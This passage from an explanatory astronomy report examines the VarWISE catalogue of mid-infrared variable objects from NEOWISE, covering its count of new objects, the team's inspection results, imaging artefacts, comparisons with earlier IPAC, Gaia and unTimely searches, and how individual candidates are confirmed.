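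Checking against SIMBAD alone was more reasonable a few years ago. The *Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) Catalog of Periodic Variable Stars* (2018) used the same test for its 50,296 variables, with a matching radius of 5 arcseconds. It says that SIMBAD held almost all the variables from three ground-based surveys, Catalina, OGLE and ASAS.

The published lists have since grown much longer. *Gaia Data Release 3* (2022) sorts 12.4 million sources into 25 classes, although some of these sources are galaxies that only appear to vary. The CDS matched SIMBAD to that release the same year, and according to CDS's *Catalogues*, this involved about 7 million SIMBAD objects of all kinds. Even if all of them had been variables, millions of Gaia's variables would have been missing from SIMBAD. The CDS no longer adds large catalogues to SIMBAD whole, because astronomers usually study only a small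 percentage of the objects in them.

The team's training data also suggest that the SIMBAD count is too low. The training and test sets contain 1,024,537 known variables, about three times the 344,720 that Paz and colleagues count as known.

If all of them are in the finished catalogue, at most 893,545 of its objects could be new, or 47 per cent instead of 82 per cent. SIMBAD would then lack about two thirds of the known objects. This reading seems more likely because the paper describes the matching after the cuts that produced the final list.

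If they come from VARnet's 40 million flags instead, the total of 1.57 million could be about right, but only if the later cuts removed about 680,000 of them, or two thirds. The truth could also lie between these two cases.

The paper does not reconcile the figures. Anyone could resolve the discrepancy without new observations by comparing the published catalogue with the lists from Gaia and the Zwicky Transient Facility.

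The number of new objects also depends on when the check is made. Kang and colleagues released their list of variables from the same telescope in November 2025, after the prize but before the VarWISE paper. *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond* (Panyos, 2026) reports that the next Gaia release came out on 2 December 2026, with observations of 2.8 billion objects. The release includes variable stars, so some objects that were new in May may no longer be.

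### What the team found by eye

Paz and colleagues inspected 1,365 new objects from the Pure Catalog, between 81 and 262 of each type. They chose the objects by arbitrary rules, such as taking every long-period variable with "0.66" in its name. The names consist of sky coordinates, so this is close to a random draw.

| Type | Inspected | Fits the label | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algol-type eclipsing binary | 262 | 100% | 10% of these are closer to the W Ursae Majoris type |
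| W Ursae Majoris-type binary | 110 | 97% | 3% vary on two timescales at once |
| RR Lyrae star | 117 | 98% periodic | 2% may not be periodic and are in crowded fields |
| Cepheid | 229 | 82% periodic | 18% have periods near six months or a year |
| Long-period variable | 121 | 20% truly periodic | 78% not periodic; 2% false |
| Cataclysmic variable | 149 | 92% | 4% active galaxies or supernovae; 4% false |
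| Young stellar object | 81 | 85% solid, 10% likely | 5% false |
| Active galactic nucleus | 84 | 80% solid, 15% likely | 5% variable stars |
| Supernova | 212 | 9% solid | 35% possible; most of the rest are active galaxies |

An object can have the wrong label and still vary. The supernova sample has the worst score, but the active galaxies in it do change in brightness. The list is therefore useful for finding variable objects, though anyone using it to look for supernovae would waste most of their time.

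The 20 per cent for long-period variables is not an accuracy rate either, because the class deliberately includes semi-regular stars, which have no strict period, and some of the 94 non-periodic objects are probably semi-regular. Likewise, the Cepheid candidates with suspicious periods may be slower pulsating stars, or outbursts to which the search assigned a meaningless period.

For 241 of the 262 Algol-type eclipsing binaries, one of the two listed periods was right or very nearly right, although it was often unclear which one.

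Only 13 of the 1,365 objects were clearly false, but the team inspected similar numbers of rare and common types, so the overall rate has to be weighted by how common each type is. The rule used to select the objects allows a rough estimate of this. The team inspected long-period variables whose names contained "0.66". In a name such as VarWISE J141848.45-232439.6, that string can occur only in the seconds of the first coordinate, and about one name in a thousand has it. The 121 long-period variables inspected therefore imply about 121,000 in total. The rule for active galactic nuclei also selects one in a thousand and implies about 84,000 of them.

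Similar estimates for the other types bring the total to roughly 250,000, reasonably close to the actual 227,715. By these estimates, about half of the new objects in the Pure Catalog are long-period variables and a third are active galactic nuclei. Eclipsing binaries, RR Lyrae stars and Cepheids, whose folded light curves look the most convincing, account for only about one in twenty.

With these weights, about 2 per cent of the new objects in the Pure Catalog, or some 4,000, are false. This estimate is quite uncertain, since three false cases among 121 long-period variables are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5 to 7 per cent. The people who made the catalogue also inspected the objects, and they do not mention mixing in steady stars to test their own judgement. Still, the false share would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that most of these objects vary.

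The classifier did not use Gaia's distances, so they provide a partly independent check on the types it assigned. With a distance and a correction for dust, astronomers can calculate a star's luminosity. Paz and colleagues did this for the Pure Catalog objects with good enough Gaia data. The RR Lyrae candidates cluster tightly at the luminosity and colour of known RR Lyrae stars, and the Cepheid candidates are more luminous, as expected. But this check includes variables that were already known, and it leaves out objects too deep in dust for Gaia to measure, which an infrared survey is best placed to add.

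Long-period variables are unusually common in the direction of the Sagittarius Dwarf Galaxy, a small companion of the Milky Way. There are also concentrations of supposed active galactic nuclei in star-forming regions, where there is no reason to expect extra distant galaxies, so some of them must be young stars. The team advises anyone who needs a clean sample to leave out those regions, the Magellanic Clouds and the area near the Galactic plane.

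### Why a steady source can appear to vary

When two stars merge into one point of light, the software may measure them inconsistently. For example, a star might have errors of 2 per cent and a neighbour a tenth as bright. If the measured flux includes the neighbour's light in only half of the exposures, the light curve jumps between two levels that are five times the error apart. The span between its 5th and 95th percentiles is then about 7.6 times the error, which is enough for the Pure Catalog.

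The catalogue has a column that marks likely blends, but it misses some. Two of the RR Lyrae candidates that the team inspected were not marked, although Gaia resolves several stars within the area that NEOWISE blurs into one.

Bright stars can make other sources falsely appear variable in two ways. They leave afterimages on the detector, which can add light to whatever falls on the same spot in a later exposure. They also produce diffraction spikes, the straight rays that extend from a bright star in a telescope image. If a spike crosses a fainter source in only some exposures, the source seems to brighten and fade. The archive's artefact flags should have removed such measurements, but they missed a long spike that spoiled one of the young-star candidates.

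Paz and colleagues also found an error in the NEOWISE processing that they believe nobody had reported before. When a source lies where the glow of a nebula changes steeply, the software sometimes records it as much fainter than it is. The listed uncertainty also grows, but not enough to cover the mistake, so the faint measurements look like real dimming.

This problem caused at least six of the 13 clearly false cases, three among the young stars and three among the long-period variables. It is especially hard to spot among young stars, because they form in nebulae and many really do fade irregularly as dust passes in front of them. An astronomer would therefore expect a real young star to look like a red source in a glowing cloud, with occasional dips in brightness.

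The Pure Catalog has no cut designed to remove these cases. Its columns flag blends and afterimages but not nebular edges or diffraction spikes. Paz and colleagues advise users who work in nebulous regions to check the data themselves. Users can trace the faint points to particular exposures with the table that links each object to its original detections, then look at the images.

### The 1.35 million objects without an inspection

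Paz and colleagues report no similar inspection of the Extended Catalog, so the reliability of most of the new objects is unknown. The results for the Pure Catalog do not apply to the other objects, because each of them failed at least one of that catalog's conditions.

SIMBAD lists half of the Pure Catalog as variable but only 8 per cent of the remaining objects. Many false detections among the remaining objects would produce this difference, but so would many faint or weakly varying objects that earlier surveys missed. Both are probably present, and the percentages alone are not enough to work out how many there are of each.

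The number of new variables the project found depends mostly on this unmeasured share. The total is about 1.43 million if 90 per cent of the new objects outside the Pure Catalog vary, 900,000 if half do, and 360,000 if a tenth do. All three totals use the SIMBAD definition of new, so a comparison with Gaia's lists could lower them. Inspecting 400 randomly chosen objects would measure the share to within about five percentage points and take less work than the inspection the team has already done.

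For now, the Pure Catalog is better for selecting targets for other telescopes, where each false candidate wastes observing time, and for studying a type of object as a group. It still contains some doubtful labels, because an object that varies strongly can be included with a confidence below 0.8. A researcher who wants only one type should therefore also apply IRSA's recommended minimum confidence of 0.9.

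The Extended Catalog suits searches for rare or heavily obscured objects, where missing a real one is worse than examining several false ones. It is also useful to an astronomer who wants to know whether a particular star's infrared brightness changes. In both cases the user still has to look at the light curve.

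## Whether NASA missed them: other searches of the same data

No published work describes a NASA search for the 1.5 million objects in the full single-exposure table, although BGR's headline, which said that NASA had missed them, suggests that the agency looked and failed. Kirkpatrick has said that nobody had tried to classify all the significant variability in the table, and two papers by other teams support him. The 2018 *Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE) Catalog of Periodic Variable Stars* describes the data, then about 100 billion rows, as too large to analyse whole. In November 2025, Kang and colleagues wrote that there had still been no systematic search for variables that change quickly.

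The mission's purpose explains much of this. NASA restarted the telescope to find asteroids and comets, which does not require following the same star for ten years. Even the original survey "was not designed to identify variables", according to *Variability Flagging in the WISE Preliminary Data Release* (Hoffman, Cutri and colleagues, 2012).

The headline's contrast between NASA and a student is misleading. NASA paid for the telescope and for Paz's work, and Caltech runs the archive under a NASA contract, according to IRSA (2026). Roc Cutri, one of Paz's co-authors, helped write IPAC's 2012 paper on variable sources and its 2014 plan for a database of them. IPAC's astronomers knew the data contained a great many variables and had been marking likely ones in their public catalogues for more than a decade.

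### IPAC's own lists of likely variables

Hoffman and colleagues, all of them at IPAC, worked with the first public WISE catalogue, which covered 57 per cent of the sky and contained 257 million objects. They gave each object a flag from 0 to 9 in each band. Going back to every single measurement was impractical at that scale, so they used a number that the catalogue already listed, the standard deviation s of the object's measurements. They compared it with σ, the usual scatter for objects of the same brightness:

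χ² = M × s² / σ²

Here M is the number of exposures. They used χ² to calculate Q, the probability that a steady source's measurements would scatter at least this much by chance. The flag is −log₁₀ Q, rounded down, so a flag of 7 means at most one chance in ten million. With 12 exposures, an object's measurements have to scatter about 2.2 times as much as usual to reach 7.

The method found 459,906 objects with a flag of 7 or more in at least one band. About 5 per cent of them matched known variables in SIMBAD. The other 437,000 or so would have counted as new variable candidates in 2012 under the test that Paz and colleagues later applied to VarWISE. Hoffman and colleagues estimated that blending and artefacts affected about 20 per cent of the objects with a flag of 7 and about 2 per cent of those with a flag of 9. IPAC's next release covered the whole sky and marked more than 6.8 million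 objects as significantly variable.

IPAC changed the method again for AllWISE. IRSA's *Updated flux variability statistics (var_flg)* explains that the new flag weights correlated changes in neighbouring bands twice as heavily as scatter within one band. A source that varies strongly in W1 without a matching change in W2 scores at most 3 in W1, which IRSA treats as non-variable. This removes many artefacts because they often affect the two bands differently.

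About 1.5 million of the 112 million AllWISE sources brighter than magnitude 14 in W1, or 1.3 per cent, have the top variability flag of 9. NASA's archive therefore already contained as many likely variables by November 2013 as were announced in the headlines of 2026. The equal numbers are a coincidence, and nobody has published how far the two sets overlap. Paz and colleagues did not start from the AllWISE flags, because the flags cover only January 2010 to February 2011 and many sources varied visibly only later. They do not report how many of their candidates already had a high flag, though this would be easy to check because they had matched their objects to AllWISE to get magnitudes.

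### The database that IPAC planned

A flag does not give an object's period or type. IPAC planned to add both in a WISE Variable Source Database, which Frank Masci, Cutri and two colleagues described in 2014 in *Automated Classification of Periodic Variable Stars*. They intended to start from AllWISE sources with a flag of 6 or more, and expected to classify "close to one million" periodic candidates reliably. Each entry would have a light curve, a period and a probability for each type. In a test on 1,653 known variables, their program correctly sorted about 82 per cent into three types.

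The database does not seem to have appeared. In 2018 the *Catalog of Periodic Variable Stars* described itself as the first all-sky catalogue of variable stars in the mid-infrared. Kang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a comprehensive catalogue was still unavailable. Neither paper says what happened to IPAC's plan.

The plan relied on the original survey, which gave a typical star near the ecliptic only about 24 exposures in two visits. For most of the sky, Masci and his colleagues could recover periods only up to about three days. VarWISE resembles a later version of the same project, with about nine times as many measurements per source and more types of object. The word "missed" is closest to accurate here, because IPAC knew the data could support such a catalogue and had designed one, but the full catalogue came out only after Paz joined.

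### Searches that started from the flags

Astronomers elsewhere used IPAC's flags to reduce the data to a manageable size. For the 2018 catalogue, Xiaodian Chen and four colleagues selected 2.7 million AllWISE sources with a flag of 6 or more and combined five years of WISE and NEOWISE measurements for each one. They searched for periods between 0.143 and 10 days, and 68,034 candidates passed their first cuts.

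They then removed sources whose measurements were unevenly spread over the folded light curve, and those whose best period changed by more than 10 per cent once the fifth year of data was added. This left 50,296 periodic variables, about 69 per cent of them new. The strict cuts also removed many real periodic variables. Of the known variables within the telescope's range, the search confirmed 80 per cent of W Ursae Majoris binaries but only 46 per cent of Algol-type binaries.

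Petrosky, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Variability, periodicity and contact binaries in WISE*, also began with flags of 6 or more. They kept only sources between magnitudes 8 and 15, and dropped extended sources, such as nearby galaxies, and every source with an artefact warning. Their final sample had about 450,000 light curves, which they searched for periods as short as 0.05 days.

To decide which periods to trust, they ran the same search on 20,000 artificial light curves that contained only random noise but had the telescope's real timing. They accepted a real source only if its signal was stronger than 99.9 per cent of the signals from artificial light curves with a similar number of measurements. About 56,000 sources passed, of which about 51,000 were binary stars. Periodic sources made up 23 per cent of the sources with a flag of 9 and 5 per cent of those with a flag of 6.

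Petrosky and colleagues also tested simple statistics that describe how a source's brightness measurements are distributed. These identified periodic variables about as well as the period search did, with much less computation. This makes the missing comparison between VARnet and simple statistics more important, since both are meant to avoid running a period search on every source.

Because both searches relied on the AllWISE flags, they could find only sources that had varied noticeably by February 2011. A young star that was steady in 2010 and began to flicker in 2015 would be in neither catalogue, even if the flickering was obvious in the later data.

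### Eight million variables from combined images

Kang and colleagues avoided this limit by searching unTimely, a catalogue built from images that combine all the exposures of a visit. It covers 2010 to 2020 and takes up about 4 terabytes, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. They started with AllWISE sources that were not extended and searched every visit's table for a match within 3 arcseconds of each one. They kept only sources with more than 10 measurements in their light curves.

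The unTimely software aggressively separates stars that lie close together. It sometimes measures a source as one object in most visits but splits it into two in others, which makes the source appear to dim even though its brightness hasn't changed. Such mistakes rarely happen in both W1 and W2 during the same visit, so Kang and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.6 between the two light curves.

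That filter is lenient. With 16 visits and purely random noise, about one steady source in 140 would pass it by chance, or about 3.5 million out of 500 million. The next step had to remove most of these.

For that step, Kang and colleagues calculated 12 statistics for each light curve, including the interquartile range and others that Sokolovsky and colleagues had compared. Each source is then a point in a 12-dimensional space. A Gaussian mixture model describes the points as overlapping clouds, each with a bell-shaped density. Usually the user must choose the number of clouds, but Kang and colleagues used a version with a Dirichlet process, which estimates the number from the data.

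The model needs no labelled examples. Kang and colleagues chose it because they had too few sources that were known to be steady. They assumed that the largest cloud consisted of steady sources and measured how far each source lay from its centre:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the source's list of statistics, μ is the centre of the cloud and Σ describes the cloud's width in every direction. With a single statistic, d is the number of standard deviations from the centre. If steady sources scatter by 0.05 magnitudes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, a source that scatters by 0.08 has a d of 3. With several statistics, the formula also accounts for those that tend to rise and fall together, so it does not count the same scatter twice.

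Because measurements of faint sources scatter more than those of bright ones, the team repeated the procedure for each 0.1-magnitude slice of brightness. The slices run from magnitude 8.0 to 18.3 in W1 and from 8.0 to 17.2 in W2.

Two more filters followed. One removed light curves whose variation came almost entirely from one or two points, a sign that the software had split the source in those visits. The other removed sources with a best period between 345 and 385 days, because afterimages can produce a false yearly cycle. The telescope's scan direction reverses every six months, so a bright star may pass over a given spot on the detector just before a fainter source in one visit and after it in the next. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the sources this filter removed may be real variables, and they plan to list them in a separate table.

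| Sources that vary | Number |
|---|---|
| In W1 | 8,256,042 |
| In W2 | 7,147,661 |
| In both bands | 4,294,039 |
| In at least one band | 11,109,664 |

The last row follows from the other three. Only about half of the W1 variables also count as variable in W2, even though every source had to show some correlation between the bands.

The paper's description of its main cut does not fit these totals. A source counts as variable if its distance d is above the 99.7th percentile of all sources, which would select 0.3 per cent of them, or at most 2.2 million if the search had included every object in AllWISE. To get 8.3 million, the team would have needed about 2.8 billion sources. They may have set the cut using only the steady sources, which would let many more objects exceed it, but the paper does not say so.

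It is also hard to judge how many of the 8.3 million are real. Kang and colleagues looked at thousands of randomly chosen light curves and report that this "effectively confirmed their variability". They do not say how many failed, whereas Paz and colleagues give results for each type they inspected.

The two catalogues also contain different information. Kang and colleagues provide a best period for each variable, measures of how regular and how lopsided the variation is, and two scores for how unusual the light curve looks. To calculate the two scores, they trained a neural network to compress each light curve into a short list of numbers and rebuild it, then searched the lists for outliers. They do not sort the variables into types such as eclipsing binaries or active galaxies. Kirkpatrick's statement that nobody had tried to classify all the variability therefore still holds after their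 work, although they searched for variables on a larger scale.

### What combining exposures gains and loses

Combining a visit's exposures reduces noise but hides fast changes. Suppose that single exposures of a faint source have an error of 0.1 magnitudes. The average of 12 then has an error of about 0.03. The table compares a galaxy that changes over several years with the pulsating star that has a period of 0.6 days:

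| Object | True swing either side of the mean | Swing in single exposures | Swing in visit averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly changing galaxy | 0.15 magnitudes | 1.5 times the error | 5.2 times the error |
| Star with a 0.6-day period | 0.30 magnitudes | 3 times the error | 1.2 times the error |

The galaxy would fail VarWISE's cut, which requires a swing of about 2.3 times the error for a smooth wave, but its variation would be obvious in the visit averages. Away from the Galactic plane, the star would pass the cut, but it would look almost steady in the averages because averaging leaves only 12 per cent of its swing.

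VarWISE could in principle detect the galaxy too, since twelve separate measurements contain the same information as their average. But its cut compares the spread of single measurements with the error of a single measurement, so adding more exposures does not make it more sensitive to small, slow changes. Sources too faint to appear in any single exposure can be detected only in combined images.

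Kang and colleagues recommend using both kinds of data. An astronomer can find a candidate in their list, then look up its single exposures to see what happened within each visit. This works for all but the faintest sources.

### Why one count is four times the other

The W1 list from Kang and colleagues has 4.3 times as many objects as VarWISE's Extended Catalog. Much of the difference is probably because they searched more than two magnitudes fainter than VarWISE, which effectively stops at magnitude 16 in W1. They could also detect smaller changes over months and years in brighter sources.

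False variables may account for some of the rest. The correlation filter lets millions of steady sources through, and the paper does not make clear how many of these the next step removed. VarWISE's cuts are strict by comparison, especially near the Galactic plane, where they remove many real variables. A larger count therefore does not show that a search was better.

Nobody has published a count of how many objects the two catalogues share. Paz and colleagues mention Kang and colleagues' catalogue in their introduction but do not compare it with VarWISE object by object. Kang and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their tables would be available "online soon". The totals alone show that at least 6.3 million objects in their W1 list are not in VarWISE, even if every VarWISE object is in theirs.

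A comparison would help most with slow variables, such as long-period stars and active galaxies, because both methods should detect the brighter ones. If an object appeared in both lists, its variation would be less likely to come from a mistake in grouping detections or splitting merged stars. Afterimages could still produce false variables in both lists. For short-period stars, absence from the list by Kang and colleagues would mean little, since their data average out most of the change.

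### The ecliptic poles

*A Catalog of Mid-infrared Variable Sources in the Ecliptic Poles* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) covers the sky within 5 degrees of each ecliptic pole, about 157 square degrees in total. VarWISE's gaps there total about 27 square degrees, so it also covers most of the catalogue's area.

They averaged single exposures over 30-day periods, so their search also misses changes that take hours or days. A source had to vary significantly in both W1 and W2, with a correlation above 0.7 between the bands. This gave 7,644 candidates in the north and 48,132 in the south.

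When Kim and colleagues looked at the light curves, they found many with a suspicious one-year cycle, again from afterimages. In these cases the brightness differs most between dates half a year apart and least between dates a full year apart. They removed every source with this pattern, which cut the northern list by 64 per cent and the southern one by 43 per cent. The final counts are 2,764 and 27,581. (The paper's closing summary gives slightly lower numbers, 2,702 and 27,514.)

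The south has ten times as many variables as the north, mainly because the search area there includes part of the Large Magellanic Cloud, a neighbouring galaxy. The southern area is also more crowded. About 29 per cent of its variables have more than one Gaia source within 2 arcseconds, compared with 2 per cent in the north.

Afterimages matter for VarWISE because almost two thirds of the northern candidates were false even after Kim and colleagues required agreement between the bands. The share may differ away from the poles. The Pure Catalog leaves out objects marked as likely afterimages, but the Extended Catalog keeps them.

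### Searches for particular objects and outbursts

Several teams have each searched the data for one kind of object. *Mid-Infrared Variability in Nearby Galaxies from the MaNGA Sample* (2024) reports a search for active galactic nuclei among 10,220 galaxies, in which changes of about 7 per cent in W2 were usually detectable. *A population of mid-infrared large-amplitude variable young stellar objects from unTimely* (2024) reports a search for young stars that vary strongly in a strip of the Galactic plane 55 degrees long and 2 degrees wide.

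Kishalay De and colleagues have searched the whole sky for outbursts by subtracting images. Their software subtracts a reference image, usually made from the 2010 and 2011 data, from the combined image of the same area from one visit. This removes steady stars and galaxies and leaves anything that has brightened or faded. It also removes most of the light of a steady star that blends with a variable one. In a VarWISE light curve, that extra light makes the change look smaller.

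Subtraction introduces its own errors. A star that moves across the sky leaves a bright spot next to a dark one. *Ghosts of eruptions past* (2026) illustrates this in a search for the infrared glow of dust warmed by light from old supernovae. Scattered light from bright stars can also look like a new source. According to *A New Population of Mid-Infrared-Selected Tidal Disruption Events* (2024), such artefacts dominate detections at only 5 to 6 times the noise. Most published searches therefore use a minimum of about 10 times the noise.

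That 2024 paper describes a search for stars torn apart by black holes. The search began with 2,333 changing sources at the centres of galaxies within about 650 million light years, then narrowed the list. *Rapidly evolving Galactic plane outbursts in NEOWISE* (2023) describes an earlier search of the Milky Way's plane, which found 49 fast outbursts, including 27 known novae. De and MacLeod (2024) used the same method in *Disappearance of a massive star in the Andromeda Galaxy* to find a star that brightened in the infrared and later vanished, probably because it collapsed into a black hole.

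The subtraction search has found several thousand changing sources, according to *SPHEREx as a frontier for infrared transients* (2026). VarWISE's cuts left 73,490 outburst candidates, but the two counts are not directly comparable because De and colleagues set a higher significance threshold and many of VarWISE's supernova candidates are active galaxies that vary all the time. The paper describing the subtraction method in full was still in preparation in February 2026, and no one has published a match between the search's detections and VarWISE.

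## Objects singled out so far and how candidates are confirmed

Paz's 2024 paper describes seven objects that VARnet flagged in its trials. Two were eclipsing binaries that astronomers already knew about. Paz and colleagues plot light curves for 54 new candidates from VarWISE, six of each type. Neither paper reports new spectra, so the other objects remain candidates, although the evidence for some is strong.

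### Finds from the 2024 trials

VARnet flagged one source in the southern sky that Paz could not find in any catalogue or earlier paper. When he folded its light curve at a period of 5.877 days, the faint points lined up in what he calls "a possible transit signal". The source is probably an eclipsing binary. If its two stars are alike, the orbital period is twice as long.

Another flag led to the galaxy LEDA 358365, which brightened in June 2023 and was back to normal at the telescope's next visit. Paz searched lists of known outbursts and found that astronomers had already recorded this one as AT 2023lkp, so the brightening is very unlikely to be an artefact in the NEOWISE images. Paz concluded from the event's short duration and its position in a galaxy that it was a supernova. Its name still has the prefix AT, for "astronomical transient", whereas a supernova confirmed with a spectrum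 normally gets the prefix SN.

A second galaxy, LEDA 340305, was brightest in May 2016, but it brightened too slowly for a supernova to be the cause. Sharper images show an irregular shape with long spiral arms, which suggests a past collision. Paz thinks the collision may have driven gas towards the central black hole and made the nucleus active.

The least certain result is a period of 30.368 days for a third galaxy, LEDA 174461. Paz writes that the best fold is "not overwhelmingly convincing". Six such periods add up to 182.2 days, almost exactly the gap between visits, so the telescope returned at nearly the same point of the supposed cycle each time. The measurements therefore bunch together in one part of the folded plot, so they can't be used to tell whether the brightness really repeats. Active galactic nuclei also rarely have regular periods. The variation itself looks more secure,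 because Paz checked the WISE images and traced the changes to the galaxy's nucleus rather than to two other objects close to it.

### Unusual binaries in VarWISE

If two stars follow a circular orbit, the second eclipse comes exactly half a cycle after the first. In three of the new VarWISE binaries the spacing is uneven, which means that the orbits are eccentric, or stretched. VarWISE J095450.67−573204.5 has a moderately eccentric orbit, while those of J185504.63+063236.9 and J201103.91+375615.7 are more stretched. For modest eccentricities, the second eclipse comes at about

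phase = 0.5 + (2/π) × e cos ω

where e is the eccentricity (zero for a circle) and ω describes which way the orbit's long axis points. For example, a second eclipse at phase 0.6 would mean that e is at least about 0.16. Tides gradually make close orbits circular, so astronomers can use binaries like these to study how long that takes.

VarWISE J002843.86+625101.0 shows the O'Connell effect, meaning that one of its two brightness peaks in each orbit is higher than the other. The peaks occur when the two stars appear side by side from Earth, and they should be equal. Paz and colleagues note that the causes are not well understood. Dark spots on one of the stars are a common suggestion, but spots have less contrast in the infrared than in visible light. Comparing the difference between the peaks in both would help test that explanation.

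The strangest of the plotted binaries is VarWISE J180414.35+675412.5. Its stars orbit each other every 0.2099375 days, or about five hours, which is very short even for a W Ursae Majoris binary. The software probably found twice this period, 0.419875 days, and the team then halved it. The doubled period is one of the trial periods in the search, while 0.2099375 days falls midway between two others.

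This binary's brightness also rises and falls over 14 to 18 days, in a pattern that changes from cycle to cycle. Paz and colleagues do not explain this second variation. They could see it only because the binary is about 1.4 degrees from the north ecliptic pole, where the telescope's overlapping scans would have kept it in view for about a month at a time. A typical visit lasts a day or two and would have covered only a small part of such a cycle. Similar binaries elsewhere in the sky could easily have a second variation that NEOWISE did not detect.

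### From a flag to a confirmed object

The star 2MASS J01542169−5944445, from the 2024 trials, shows how much work remains after an object is flagged. GALAH, a survey of stellar spectra, had listed it as chemically peculiar but not as variable. Paz suggests its companion may be a white dwarf that altered the star's chemistry by transferring gas to it in the past.

An astronomer would first check that the unfolded light curve is flat apart from occasional faint points, and that those points come from several visits and clean images. Paz saw no variation outside the eclipses, which suggests that little or no gas is now flowing between the stars.

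The next step is to fold the measurements. Folded at a period of 5.8061 days, they show one sharp dip and no second eclipse. Paz took this to mean that the companion is dim, but the star could instead have a companion similar to itself and an orbit of 11.6 days. Folding at the longer period would reveal this only if alternate eclipses had different depths.

NEOWISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds, so the eclipses could come from a fainter neighbour. Sharper images would show whether there is one. A neighbour that supplied a tenth of the combined light could dim the total by at most 10 per cent, so it couldn't cause a deeper dip.

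Colour and distance then give the size of the visible star, because colour indicates its temperature and distance indicates its luminosity. A hot star with low luminosity, for example, must be small. If a dark companion passes fully in front of the star, it blocks roughly (r/R)² of the star's light, where r is the companion's radius and R is the star's.

This simple formula creates a serious problem for the white-dwarf explanation. The table shows what three possible companions would do if the visible star is like the Sun and its orbit is circular and edge-on:

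| Companion | Orbit | Light blocked | Visible star's speed towards or away from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| White dwarf, 0.6 solar masses | 5.8 days | Less than 0.02% | Up to 52 km/s |
| Red dwarf, 0.2 solar masses | 5.8 days | About 5% | Up to 21 km/s |
| Star like the Sun | 11.6 days | Up to 50% | Up to 59 km/s |

A white dwarf is about the size of the Earth, so its transit would be far too shallow for NEOWISE to detect. The eclipses more likely come from a red dwarf or a larger star. The system might still include a white dwarf as a third member, or the unusual chemistry might have another cause.

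Astronomers could use spectra to decide between these possibilities. As the star moves towards and away from Earth, the lines in its spectrum shift to shorter and longer wavelengths. One spectrum is enough to study the star's chemistry, but measuring its orbital motion takes several, spread over the orbit. If the companion is a star like the Sun, a second set of lines should shift in the opposite direction.

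### Outbursts with infrared spectra

Astronomers have already taken this last step for some outbursts in the NEOWISE data. They used SPHEREx, a NASA space telescope that finished its first infrared survey of the whole sky in December 2025. It records a coarse spectrum from 0.75 to 5 micrometres for every point on the sky, and anyone can extract spectra from its public images. At NEOWISE's wavelengths it is about as sensitive as NEOWISE was.

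*SPHEREx as a frontier for infrared transients* presents spectra of eight bright outbursts in the Milky Way. All eight came from the image-subtraction search by De and colleagues, not from VARnet or VarWISE. Five had known types, and the team compared the other three with those five.

Two of the three are probably FU Orionis outbursts, in which gas from the disc around a young star falls onto it much faster than usual. WTP16aakapb and WTP15aaavof became about ten times brighter over fourteen years, and their SPHEREx spectra show absorption by frozen water and carbon dioxide. The team then observed both with a ground-based NASA telescope and found absorption by carbon monoxide, which is typical of these outbursts but too fine for SPHEREx to resolve. They still recommend more detailed spectra to settle the classification.

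The third, WTP24abacpo, is probably a previously unreported nova. SPHEREx detected strong emission near 4.5 micrometres, as in the three known novae. Carbon dioxide in the Earth's atmosphere blocks this light, so telescopes on the ground cannot observe it. Visible-light images from the ATLAS survey show that the outburst lasted about 100 days. NEOWISE detected the outburst only in July 2024, during its last visit to that part of the sky. The VarWISE catalogue cannot contain the object because it leaves out the mission's final months.

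SPHEREx could do the same for many VarWISE candidates, with some limits. Its pixels are 6.2 arcseconds wide, so it has trouble separating the same close neighbours that NEOWISE blurs together. It also takes about two weeks or longer to collect a full spectrum, so if a star pulsates every 0.6 days, SPHEREx records different wavelengths at different points in the pulsation, which can create false features in the spectrum. Many novae from 2023 and 2024 had also faded before SPHEREx observed them.

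Other searches have produced candidates that still need spectra. *An optical-mid-infrared color evolution tool for nova identification using WISE data* (Onuegbu, Guetta and colleagues, 2025) selected about 1,900 sources whose brightness followed a clear trend in both W1 and W2. SIMBAD listed 101 of them, including 41 known novae, but also young stars, active galaxies and long-period variables. The team then examined the remaining light curves and picked out 58 likely novae with no earlier visible-light report. Since the known objects were of several types, some of the 58 could well be something other than novae.

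*Ghosts of eruptions past* describes a search for dust warmed by old supernovae. The search used its own neural network to sort 11.1 million candidates from subtracted images, and found such dust only around Cassiopeia A, a known supernova remnant.

No paper using VarWISE to study particular objects seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The catalogue had been public for about seven months, a short period in which to obtain telescope time, observe and publish.

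### Checks with visible light

Gaia's December 2026 release makes it much easier to check candidates that are bright enough in visible light. Max Planck Institute for Astronomy's *A Bonanza for Astronomy* (2026) reports that this release is the first to include the individual measurements of all its 2.8 billion objects. The previous release included series of brightness measurements for only about 11.7 million sources, according to *Gaia in Technicolor. I. A Simple Variability-Encoded Color-Magnitude Diagram* (2026). ESA's *Gaia DR4 content* lists planned matches between Gaia's objects and CatWISE2020, a catalogue made from combined WISE images. These matches would help astronomers find the right Gaia source for a VarWISE candidate.

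Gaia observed on a different schedule from NEOWISE, so a false period caused by the six-month gaps should not appear in both datasets. Comparing them would be a good test for the Cepheid candidates with periods near six months. ESA's *Gaia Data Release 4* describes an animation of variable stars that uses periods of 1 to 20 days for Cepheids and 20 to 1,000 days for long-period variables. If a six-month period is real, the star is more likely to be a long-period variable. But the release covers only Gaia's first five and a half years of observations, up to January 2020, so it cannot confirm an outburst from 2023.

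For fainter objects in the northern sky, astronomers can use the archive of Zwicky Transient Facility light curves described in *The ZTF Variability Archive (ZVAR)* (2026). Its source list includes objects about two magnitudes fainter than Gaia's does, and about 58 per cent of its entries have no Gaia counterpart. But the facility's telescope is in California, so it cannot observe far-southern objects such as 2MASS J01542169−5944445.

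The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile can observe that part of the sky. Its ten-year Legacy Survey of Space and Time is designed to photograph the southern sky repeatedly and detect much fainter objects than Gaia can. The survey could test many faint VarWISE candidates, but stars brighter than roughly magnitude 16 in visible light saturate its detectors. Gaia is better for checking the many VarWISE stars that are this bright.

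### Candidates hidden by dust

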